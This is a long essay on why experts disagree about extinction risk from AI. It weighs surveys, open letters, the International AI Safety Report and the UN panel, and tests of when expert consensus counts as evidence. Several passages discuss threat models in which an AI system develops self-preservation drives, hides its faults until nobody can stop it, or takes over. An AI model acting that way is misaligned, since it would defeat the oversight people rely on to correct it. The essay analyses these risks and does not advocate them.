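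Experts who agree about what goals AI systems will have can still disagree about whether ordinary engineering will keep those systems in check. In Field's survey, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect drives for self-preservation, but they were far more doubtful that we can always turn AI off. The survey included few safety researchers, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two groups disagree more about whether we can control AI than about what goals it will have.

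LeCun has compared safe AI to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable through years of refinement. He told TIME that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes getting a powerful system slightly wrong before turning it on would be disastrous, a view LeCun considers absurd. Aaron Scher, who works at the same institute, told TVW that the field wants to build AI far smarter than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely". He expects the attempt to go catastrophically wrong with current methods.

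Experts disagree mainly about whether engineers will get a chance to correct their mistakes. Engineers can learn from a crashed test engine because the people who build the next one are still alive and in charge. They couldn't do this if a very capable AI system hid its faults until nobody could stop it. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, describes a related difference in method. Engineers look at problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while people with a more philosophical approach consider the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. Engineers find the philosophical approach speculative, while philosophers think the engineering approach relies too much on systems that will soon be obsolete. Experiments on current systems can narrow this dispute only if both sides agree that the results apply to later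 ones.

Finally, experts disagree about whether society will adapt in time. LeCun told TIME that the printing press and the internet also helped people spread misinformation, but that the benefits were overwhelming. An essay in Noema argues that any path to extinction by rogue AI contains several checkpoints at which people could see the danger becoming urgent. On this view, we can wait for warning signs before giving the risk priority. But in 17 of their 25 interviews with researchers, Field and colleagues identified the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

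Checkpoints help only if somebody outside the companies can see them and has time to act. If AI research speeds up inside companies that keep their best systems private, the public may not learn about a checkpoint until it has passed. A slow and public process would favour the Noema argument, so this dispute depends partly on the first dispute, about speed. It also depends on politics, because governments can require companies to report what their systems can do. Even interviewees who rejected fixed limits on AI research often wanted more transparency.

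LeCun is closer to the safety leaders on one danger than their public arguments suggest. TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will control the information people receive. At the summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. They leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing AI systems from taking over by themselves.

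Experts can also agree about every fact and still disagree about what to do. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. Field describes LeCun as putting the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, but the figure in the statement Field cites is less than 1 per cent. That difference would hardly matter for an ordinary business risk, but by Price's rule it can matter a great deal here, because a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming. LeCun also told TIME that there is "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems", and many people who are very worried about future systems would agree.

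### Who is best placed to judge?

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), who studied missile guidance systems, proposed that the people who build a technology are often quite uncertain about it because they know its weak points. People one step removed, such as managers and users, see fewer of these weak points and are more confident. Outsiders who distrust the technology are also uncertain. On a plot of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident people in the middle form the trough.

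O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey of AI researchers fits this pattern. But they mostly found that researchers have many different worries, which does not show that each of them is uncertain, since they could be confident about different things. If anything, the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest the opposite, because researchers at the leading companies saw a clearer path ahead than academics did.

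In her study of climate modelling, Myanna Lahsen found it hard to separate the producers of climate models from the users, and the modellers were sometimes worse than users at noticing a model's faults. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may know how a system was trained, while an outside tester knows more about how it fails. We therefore can't rank experts by how close they are to the technology. It is better to ask which of the four disputes each group knows something about.

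Machine-learning researchers know how present systems learn and where they fail, so their opinions on how far current methods can go should carry a good deal of weight. Their work teaches them less about how governments will react or how far more capable systems might behave. Yampolskiy points out that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers also chose careers in AI and depend on funding for it, which may make them optimistic. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies, universities and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks, but asking computer scientists is a poor way to settle that question.

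Safety specialists have spent the most time on whether AI systems will acquire harmful goals and whether people can supervise them, so their arguments and experiments on those questions deserve attention. Their average probability of disaster is much weaker evidence, because most of them entered the field already worried, and many depend on donors who share the worry. People who are already convinced can also be careless with evidence that supports their view. For example, Scher told TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", although the survey question also covered disempowerment.

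Organisers choose superforecasters for their accuracy, so this group is less likely than the others to have formed around a shared opinion of AI. That makes them useful for checking whether a specialist's probabilities are consistent and whether an argument persuades a careful outsider. But most of them have little technical knowledge, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts.

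Company insiders see new systems first, and may know about dangerous behaviour or a disappointing result months before the public does. This advantage will grow if companies keep their best systems private. The interview study's count of 17 out of 25 people who expect this may be too high, because in its detailed results only half of the 20 who answered clearly did. Insiders' salaries, and often their shares, also depend on the company's success, and many insiders cannot speak freely. These pressures can lead them to exaggerate what a system can do or to play down its dangers. An employee who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning is probably sincere, but may still be wrong.

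Social scientists know most about how institutions respond to new technologies, who is harmed first and how companies influence regulation. This helps them judge whether society will adapt, which technical researchers often have to guess. But social scientists know less about what future AI systems will be able to do, and past technologies may be a poor guide if AI can eventually do research by itself. They are subject to selection effects too, because their disciplines reward people for questioning the claims of powerful companies. A question such as whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time is best answered by combining their knowledge of governments with an insider's knowledge of what companies conceal.

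## What do joint statements and official reports show?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a one-sentence letter about slowing AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Those 1,324 people would be about two-thirds of the employees who seriously considered signing if there were 2,000 of them, but only about 7 per cent if there were 20,000. We don't know how many there were, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign a letter. AI Impacts does know how many researchers did not respond to its survey, so we can work out how far non-response might distort the results.

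People can't register disagreement on a joint statement, so the number of signatures only rises, and it depends on the organisers' effort as well as on support. Some employees may decline to sign because they worry about their jobs. Organisers keep the wording short or vague because every extra claim gives somebody a reason to refuse. The safest interpretation of a joint statement is therefore that its signatories believe only what they had to believe to sign it honestly.

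### The main statements

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories had to accept only the fourth of the six claims, that the risk deserves priority. They did not have to agree on how extinction might happen, so someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could sign alongside someone who fears a system that nobody can switch off. The statement was still historically important because nobody could truthfully claim afterwards that everyone building AI dismissed the danger.

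The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Superintelligence here means AI vastly more capable than humans, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000, and the institute's website now shows about 134,000.

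Hinton and Bengio were among the first signatories, along with Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. This mixture is good evidence that distrust of superintelligence crosses party lines, but weak evidence of what experts think. People could sign for different reasons, such as fear of extinction, unemployment or concentrated power. They had to support a conditional ban, and presumably doubt that anyone can yet build superintelligence safely, but they did not have to think it is coming soon or would probably kill us.

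The signatories made scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban but did not define the term. If consensus means near-unanimity, a few dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If a two-thirds majority is enough, the ban could end while a third of the field still considered the technology unsafe.

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, makes a milder demand. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories want the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that these tools would make a slowdown possible if one ever becomes necessary. The headline of Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* therefore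 overstates the letter's request. Employees could sign the letter whether they want a slowdown tomorrow or never expect to need one. In a similarly cautious endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI says it believes the world may need to slow down "at some point in the future".

The letter supports only one policy, preparing to slow down. It names no danger, so it leaves the other five claims open. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever all signed, so the letter is more than a protest by discontented junior staff. But some employees may have found it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, after their bosses signed. AI companies might also welcome a government-imposed slowdown that applies to their competitors, which makes the letter weaker evidence of alarm than if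 its signatories had nothing to gain.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al.), published on 28 September 2026, is much more detailed. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It discusses the possibility that AI will compress years of its own progress into months or less. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced systems. If AI could do their work, a company could run enough copies at once to add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These copies would help build better AI systems, which would do still more research. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports the paper's estimate that, if nothing slows the process, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

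The condition matters a great deal. The paper itself notes that training a large model takes three months or more, so progress at that speed would have to come from shorter training runs or from improvements that don't require a new model. It also mentions shortages of data and computing power, and diminishing returns from research.

Part of the paper's evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* notes that the company's observations do not independently confirm the paper's hypotheses, and that the authors call their evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first reports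 that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but then correctly reports that the authors consider one far from certain.

Chan and colleagues support the claims that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe, that humans could lose control of it, and that governments should treat both dangers as urgent. They mention extinction as an extreme possibility but do not call it likely. They want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI is doing, and prepare ways to limit the pace of progress. They do not call for an immediate halt, and they warn that badly designed rules could let a government restrain every company except one it favours.

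Readers can check the paper's arguments, which they can't do with a one-sentence statement, so its value depends less on who wrote it. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so we can't treat the paper as the official position of OpenAI or Anthropic. The four documents also don't represent four independent groups of experts, since Hinton and Bengio put their names to three of them.

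### Official assessments

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, leading a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to an advisory panel, to prominent researchers who serve as senior advisers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The nominating countries include China but not the United States.

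When experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe both sides and usually explain each side's reasons. On loss of control, they cite six works for the view that an outcome as extreme as extinction is plausible, and four for the opposite view, that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They do not estimate how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't tell whether the field is evenly split or one side is a small minority. They also give no figure when they write that "most experts" expect AI to go on improving.

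The 2026 edition focuses on what its authors call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered. This omission does not mean that experts now consider those subjects unimportant.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The report used research published before December 2025 and stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By September, Exame reported that the best systems complete tasks that take a specialist hours or days. The two statements may be based on different levels of reliability, but the difference is a good reason to check the report's reassuring judgment about present systems against newer evidence.

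The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a much narrower purpose. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on a list of useful research into how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones, and monitor and control them once they are in use. Researchers who consider extinction absurd could accept the whole list because they want reliable software. The consensus is about what is worth studying, so it is not evidence of agreement on how dangerous AI is. The participants were also invited rather than sampled from the field.

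The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The members serve in a personal capacity and have no power to regulate, according to UN News (2026).

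The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, is the panel's first assessment. It describes existing harms in some detail, including sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs. It also states that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between AI's abilities and our ability to manage its risks may lead to catastrophe. It gives no probability of extinction.

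The panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about how AI will affect employment or productivity, and that the actual danger of AI-assisted biological attacks is poorly understood. Its mandate excludes military uses, so it doesn't cover an important source of danger. Although the members aim not to prescribe policy, they call a UN-based forum for talks between companies, governments and scientists "one promising option", which comes close to a recommendation.

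A disclaimer in the panel's report describes it as "a broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Some UN officials have made stronger claims. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the unequal effects described in the report were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to the United Nations. "Verified" is too strong because the panel mostly reviewed other people's research, though there is good evidence that poorer countries have less access to AI.

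The UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* agree on much, but they should not count as two independent findings. Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on both. The UN panel also relies on the earlier report for several points and lists it twice in its references.

### Comparison with climate reports

Many people hope that these assessments will do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done for the climate. The IPCC assesses published research for the world's governments. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and dealt with some 78,000 review comments. Its procedure differs from those of the AI reports in several respects:

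| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected bureau selects them | A writing team works under the chair; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members |
| How authors express uncertainty | A fixed scale for likelihood and another for confidence | Ordinary words, with some forecasts | Ordinary words, with a list of evidence gaps |
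| What governments approve | The summary for policymakers, line by line | Nothing | Nothing |
| How often | A full assessment every five to eight years | Yearly | Yearly, with shorter briefs planned |

All three groups review research by other people, name their authors and try to separate evidence from policy. The AI authors have much less evidence to draw on. Climate scientists can compare their models with long temperature records, while many AI papers describe systems that have since been replaced. Companies also hold some of the most important evidence on AI and don't have to share it.

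Reports on AI risk could adopt the IPCC's fixed terms. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90. The reports also rate confidence in their findings from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", which one reader may take to mean 60 per cent and another 95. With a confidence scale, they could have assigned high confidence to the finding that criminals use AI for fraud and low confidence to any estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. Journalists would then find it much harder to present the two as equally well established.

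Line-by-line approval is a more doubtful advantage. Government delegates go through the IPCC's summary sentence by sentence, with scientists present to keep it consistent with the full report. A government that has approved the text can't easily dismiss it later, but the process is slow and lets delegates weaken sentences they dislike. Approval also shows what governments will accept, which may differ from what scientists believe. Even for climate change, we need separate studies to learn how many scientists agree. The AI report doesn't need this approval, so it can be published faster and with fewer constraints, but governments can ignore it more easily.

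### Whom do these documents speak for?

Critics accuse the people behind such documents of choosing a group that shares their concerns and presenting it as the whole field. Press coverage of the September paper gives them a good example. HotNews.ro ran the headline *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* ("The 'godfathers of AI' are worried that the technology will undergo a dangerous 'explosion'"), although its article says that LeCun, the third "godfather", took no part.

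The charge partly applies to the official reports too. Bengio, who has warned publicly about extinction, leads one assessment and co-chairs the other. The *International AI Safety Report* has several writers who work for organisations that specialise in AI risk. Even if they treat every source fairly, they are likely to find some questions more interesting than others, and the decision to focus on emerging risks affects what readers learn about.

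The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* both say they don't claim to speak for the field. The panel says that its members represent no government or organisation, and the report says that it need not reflect the views of any individual contributor. The report's contributors also include sceptics. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey because he found it slanted towards doom, is a senior adviser. Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, is also a senior adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor belongs to the writing group.

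This answer is fairly convincing for the *International AI Safety Report* because sceptics could object before publication, although listing someone as an adviser does not mean the writers took their advice. It does not apply to the joint statements, since all the signatories already agree with the text.

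## When is agreement among experts good evidence?

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only if the experts would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. If several astronomers separately calculate the date of an eclipse and get the same day, they are probably right, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. If a thousand people repeat the date one astronomer told them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what that astronomer said.

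Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several tests for when agreement among experts is good evidence. The tests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as the median estimate in the latest ESPAI that AI has roughly a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### Choosing between rival experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how laypeople can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe when they can't judge the subject themselves. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

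Laypeople usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more, although a polished debater can create the same impression. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, neither side had clearly run out of answers after eight weeks, so laypeople can't use this test to decide whom to believe.

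Credentials don't help either, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the same Turing Award and disagree about the danger.

To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can reasonably prefer an expert with nothing to gain, but few company researchers or safety specialists fit that description, so expert agreement on AI risk fails this test. Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole field harder to deal with, because the people a layperson would ask about it share it.

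Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only a specialist can predict today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. No expert has a record of this kind for AI catastrophes. Forecasters do have records on shorter-term questions, but in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use those records to decide whose extinction estimates to trust.

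Goldman calls his conclusions mixed. A later article, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and recommends giving up the search for a general solution.

### What 1,489 opinions are worth

Goldman's remaining kind of evidence is the number of experts on each side. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, even though they are exactly as reliable as the guru.

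Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her endorsement should multiply our odds on the claim by 4, which takes us from even odds to a probability of 80 per cent. Now a colleague agrees with her. If he would agree 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 30 per cent of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by another 3, and the probability rises to about 92 per cent. If he would agree 80 per cent of the time in either case, his agreement leaves the probability unchanged, as would agreement from any number of people like him.

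Most experts are neither blind followers nor completely independent. Statisticians can describe the cases in between with a correlation, r, between the errors of any two judges. The average of n independent estimates, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Dividing σ² by this gives the number of independent judgments that would be just as accurate:

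n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the 2024 ESPAI, 1,489 people answered one version of the extinction question. If r were 0.2, their answers would be worth

1,489 / (1 + 1,488 × 0.2) ≈ 5

independent judgments. The value 0.2 is purely an assumption for illustration, as nobody has measured r for these answers. Other values give very different results:

| Assumed correlation (r) | Equivalent number of independent judgments |
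|---|---|
| 0 | 1,489 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.2 between experts' errors is not extreme. It means that the error everyone shares is typically half as large as the errors that differ from person to person. Error here means the difference between the probability an expert gives and the one they would give after reasoning perfectly from all the available evidence. Inviting more people would not help much, because a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent experts, which is 5 when r is 0.2.

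The formula concerns the value of the answers as evidence about AI. The survey's 1,489 answers are still a large sample of what researchers think, apart from any non-response bias. But they may give only a very imprecise estimate of the danger, even if they measure opinion very precisely.

Researchers who publish at the same six venues read many of the same papers and the same news, so they surely share some errors. Forecasters seem to share errors too, since both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated all four AI results. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may presume independence until we have a reason to doubt it. Goldman replied that this presumption is unsafe because people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person. AI researchers' estimates are not fully independent, but we can't judge how dependent they are.

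A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

### When knowledge explains a consensus

However, scientists who share results, divide up the work and criticise one another usually reach better conclusions than people working alone, even though they become less independent. For this reason Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, finds Goldman's test unsatisfactory. He proposes that we trust a consensus if the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer.

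Expert agreement can often be explained by something other than the experts being right. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential paper had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, researchers believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies made money from antacids that patients had to keep taking. Experts may also agree in public for strategic reasons. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

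Miller sets three conditions for ruling out such explanations. The conditions are matters of degree, and he doesn't require unanimity. For example, a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is still a consensus that it does.

The experts must share basic standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. Otherwise they may agree only on wording, or reach the same answer for unrelated reasons, as people in an opinion poll often do. The extinction estimates do not meet this condition. Respondents could have very different outcomes in mind when they read "disempowerment", and engineers and more philosophical researchers disagree about whether thought experiments count as evidence. So even if every respondent had answered 10 per cent, we could not be sure that they agreed.

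Different kinds of evidence must also appear to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored. The evidence about AI extinction does not meet this test. Arguments about instrumental convergence and experiments in which AI systems disobey instructions support concern, but sceptics can point to the limits of present systems and to the many technologies that engineers have gradually made safe. The claim that criminals use AI for fraud meets this test much better, since its supporters can point to documented cases and don't need a theory of how future machines will behave.

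Finally, the people who agree must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus, apparently supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If we learned that tobacco companies had helped to fund all the studies, the funding would explain the agreement better than knowledge would. Agreement about AI risk partly meets this condition. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was at least 5 per cent among respondents in both industry and academia, and among those who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia. A single employer or national culture therefore can't explain the concern. But few of the respondents were women, and nearly all worked in one technical field.

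A consensus that doesn't meet Miller's conditions may still be correct, but its existence gives us no reason to believe the claim beyond the reasons the experts already had.

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that no single scientific method guarantees the truth, and that scientific claims deserve our trust when a community of experts has criticised them thoroughly, such as through peer review and attempts to repeat the work. In her view, a consensus matters because it shows that a claim has survived this process. She also thinks diverse communities are better at criticising claims, because people with different backgrounds notice different assumptions. Oreskes points out that prominent scientists objected to eugenics at the time, although people often cite it as a consensus that turned out to be wrong.

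The 10 per cent median fails her standard because respondents gave their numbers privately and did not have to defend them. Arguments about AI risk do face the kind of criticism she describes, for example when sceptics comment on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. On loss of control, that process has so far produced a description of the disagreement but no agreed estimate.

### What climate researchers counted

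The best-known scientific consensus is on climate change, and people often put it at "97 per cent". Much of the evidence for it comes from counting papers. In 2004 Oreskes reviewed 928 abstracts of articles about climate change. Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were causing most of the recent warming, a quarter took no position, and none disagreed.

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) examined 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. It classified 32.6 per cent as endorsing human-caused warming, 0.7 per cent as rejecting it and 0.3 per cent as uncertain about the cause. The other 66.4 per cent took no position. The paper's 97 per cent figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position, not among all the abstracts.

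Critics emphasized that about two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. But Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own full papers, and 1,200 replied. They rated only about 36 per cent of the papers as taking no position, and 97 per cent of the rest as agreeing that humans are causing warming. Authors may leave the claim out of an abstract because they take it for granted.

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) had earlier found a similar figure by surveying scientists directly. Of 3,146 earth scientists, 82 per cent thought that human activity contributes significantly to changes in global temperature. Of the 77 climate specialists who published mostly on climate change, 75 (97 per cent) thought so. This group is very small, but the paper counts gave the same result by another method.

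The researchers who found a 97 per cent consensus on climate change measured agreement that humans are warming the planet, not that the warming will be catastrophic or that governments should adopt a carbon tax. Anyone seeking a similar figure for AI should therefore look first at a claim such as "AI already does harm".

No comparable count of papers exists for AI extinction, and one would be hard to interpret. Most AI papers present a new method or test result and have no reason to mention extinction. We couldn't count those papers as implicit agreement, because surveys show that AI researchers disagree about the danger. Researchers who do write about extinction have usually chosen the subject because they think it matters, so it would not be surprising if a high share of their papers endorsed the concern. Climate scientists can also measure warming that has already happened, while a paper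 about extinction can offer only arguments and indirect evidence about the future.

Asking scientists directly avoids some of these problems. Peter Vickers and colleagues tested a survey that takes about ten seconds in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (2024). Coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 of their own scientists to ask how far they agreed with the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The response rate was 34 per cent (6,807 answers), more than three times that of the 2024 ESPAI.

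Researchers could use the same method for a statement about AI, such as "Nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much more capable than humans". Unlike the ESPAI median, the result would measure agreement with a claim. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers suggests that we can treat a claim as established if at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. AI researchers are nowhere near that level of agreement on extinction, since they split almost evenly over whether its probability is at least 10 per cent.

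### Practice and feedback

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when we should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment and Klein studying skilled experts, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

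Experienced neonatal nurses meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests do, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers and people who make long-term political forecasts do not meet the conditions. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, political experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

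Kahneman and Klein add that a person can be an expert at one task and not at another that looks similar. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. An AI researcher who has trained hundreds of models may likewise have excellent intuitions about which change will improve the next one, since the results arrive within days or weeks. These judgments plausibly pass both tests.

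Estimates of extinction risk fail both conditions. Nobody has found reliable cues to whether a technology will end humanity, and nobody has practised predicting it. An expert's confidence does not make up for this, because people feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. This applies equally to experts who are certain of doom and to those certain that engineers will prevent it.

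The two conditions concern intuition, so when an expert gives an explicit argument, we can judge the argument instead. But respondents filled in the ESPAI quickly, so most of their estimates of extinction risk were probably intuitive.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not use probability estimates of existential risk from AI to inform policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that none is available for existential risk from AI.

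One way to estimate a risk is to count how often similar events have happened, but extinction by AI has no suitable set of similar events, or reference class. The choice of comparison also largely determines the answer, as it did in the adversarial collaboration.

Experts can also calculate a probability from an accepted theory. Astronomers can work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth without having seen an impact, because they understand gravity. Researchers have no comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave or how societies will respond.

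That leaves personal judgment, which we could trust if the forecasters had a good record on similar questions. For very rare events, we could learn little from even a long record. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If 1 per cent was correct every time, this result had a 37 per cent chance. If the correct figure was one in a million, the result was almost certain. The result therefore favours the lower figure only slightly.

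*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Their estimates must therefore depend on something other than the data.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess anyway. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is betting on how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes down a number. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide. Ignoring the estimates is therefore not a neutral choice, because a government that does so is in effect betting that the risk is small. This doesn't show that the estimates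 are accurate enough to calculate with, and Grace recommends using them as a reason for more thorough study.

Her other reply is stronger. She argues that even poor forecasts refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, and we don't need a reliable estimate of a danger to know that someone is worried about it.

The RAND report, which is mainly about when AGI will arrive, suggests a way to plan without agreed probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for at short notice. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

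The dispute is therefore mostly about expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is above a certain level. Supporters of such a measure need a fairly trustworthy estimate of the risk, as do opponents who say the risk is too small to justify it, but neither group has one.

### What an outsider can conclude

In September 2026 Hanania asked what non-experts should do when expert estimates run from almost 0 to 100 per cent and there is no consensus to trust.

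Different ways of averaging experts' estimates give very different answers. Hanania describes a 2022 chart in which estimates ran from 0.1 to 100 per cent and were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many experts answered between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 10 and 100. If the spread were perfectly even, the median would be about 3 per cent and the mean about 14.5 per cent.

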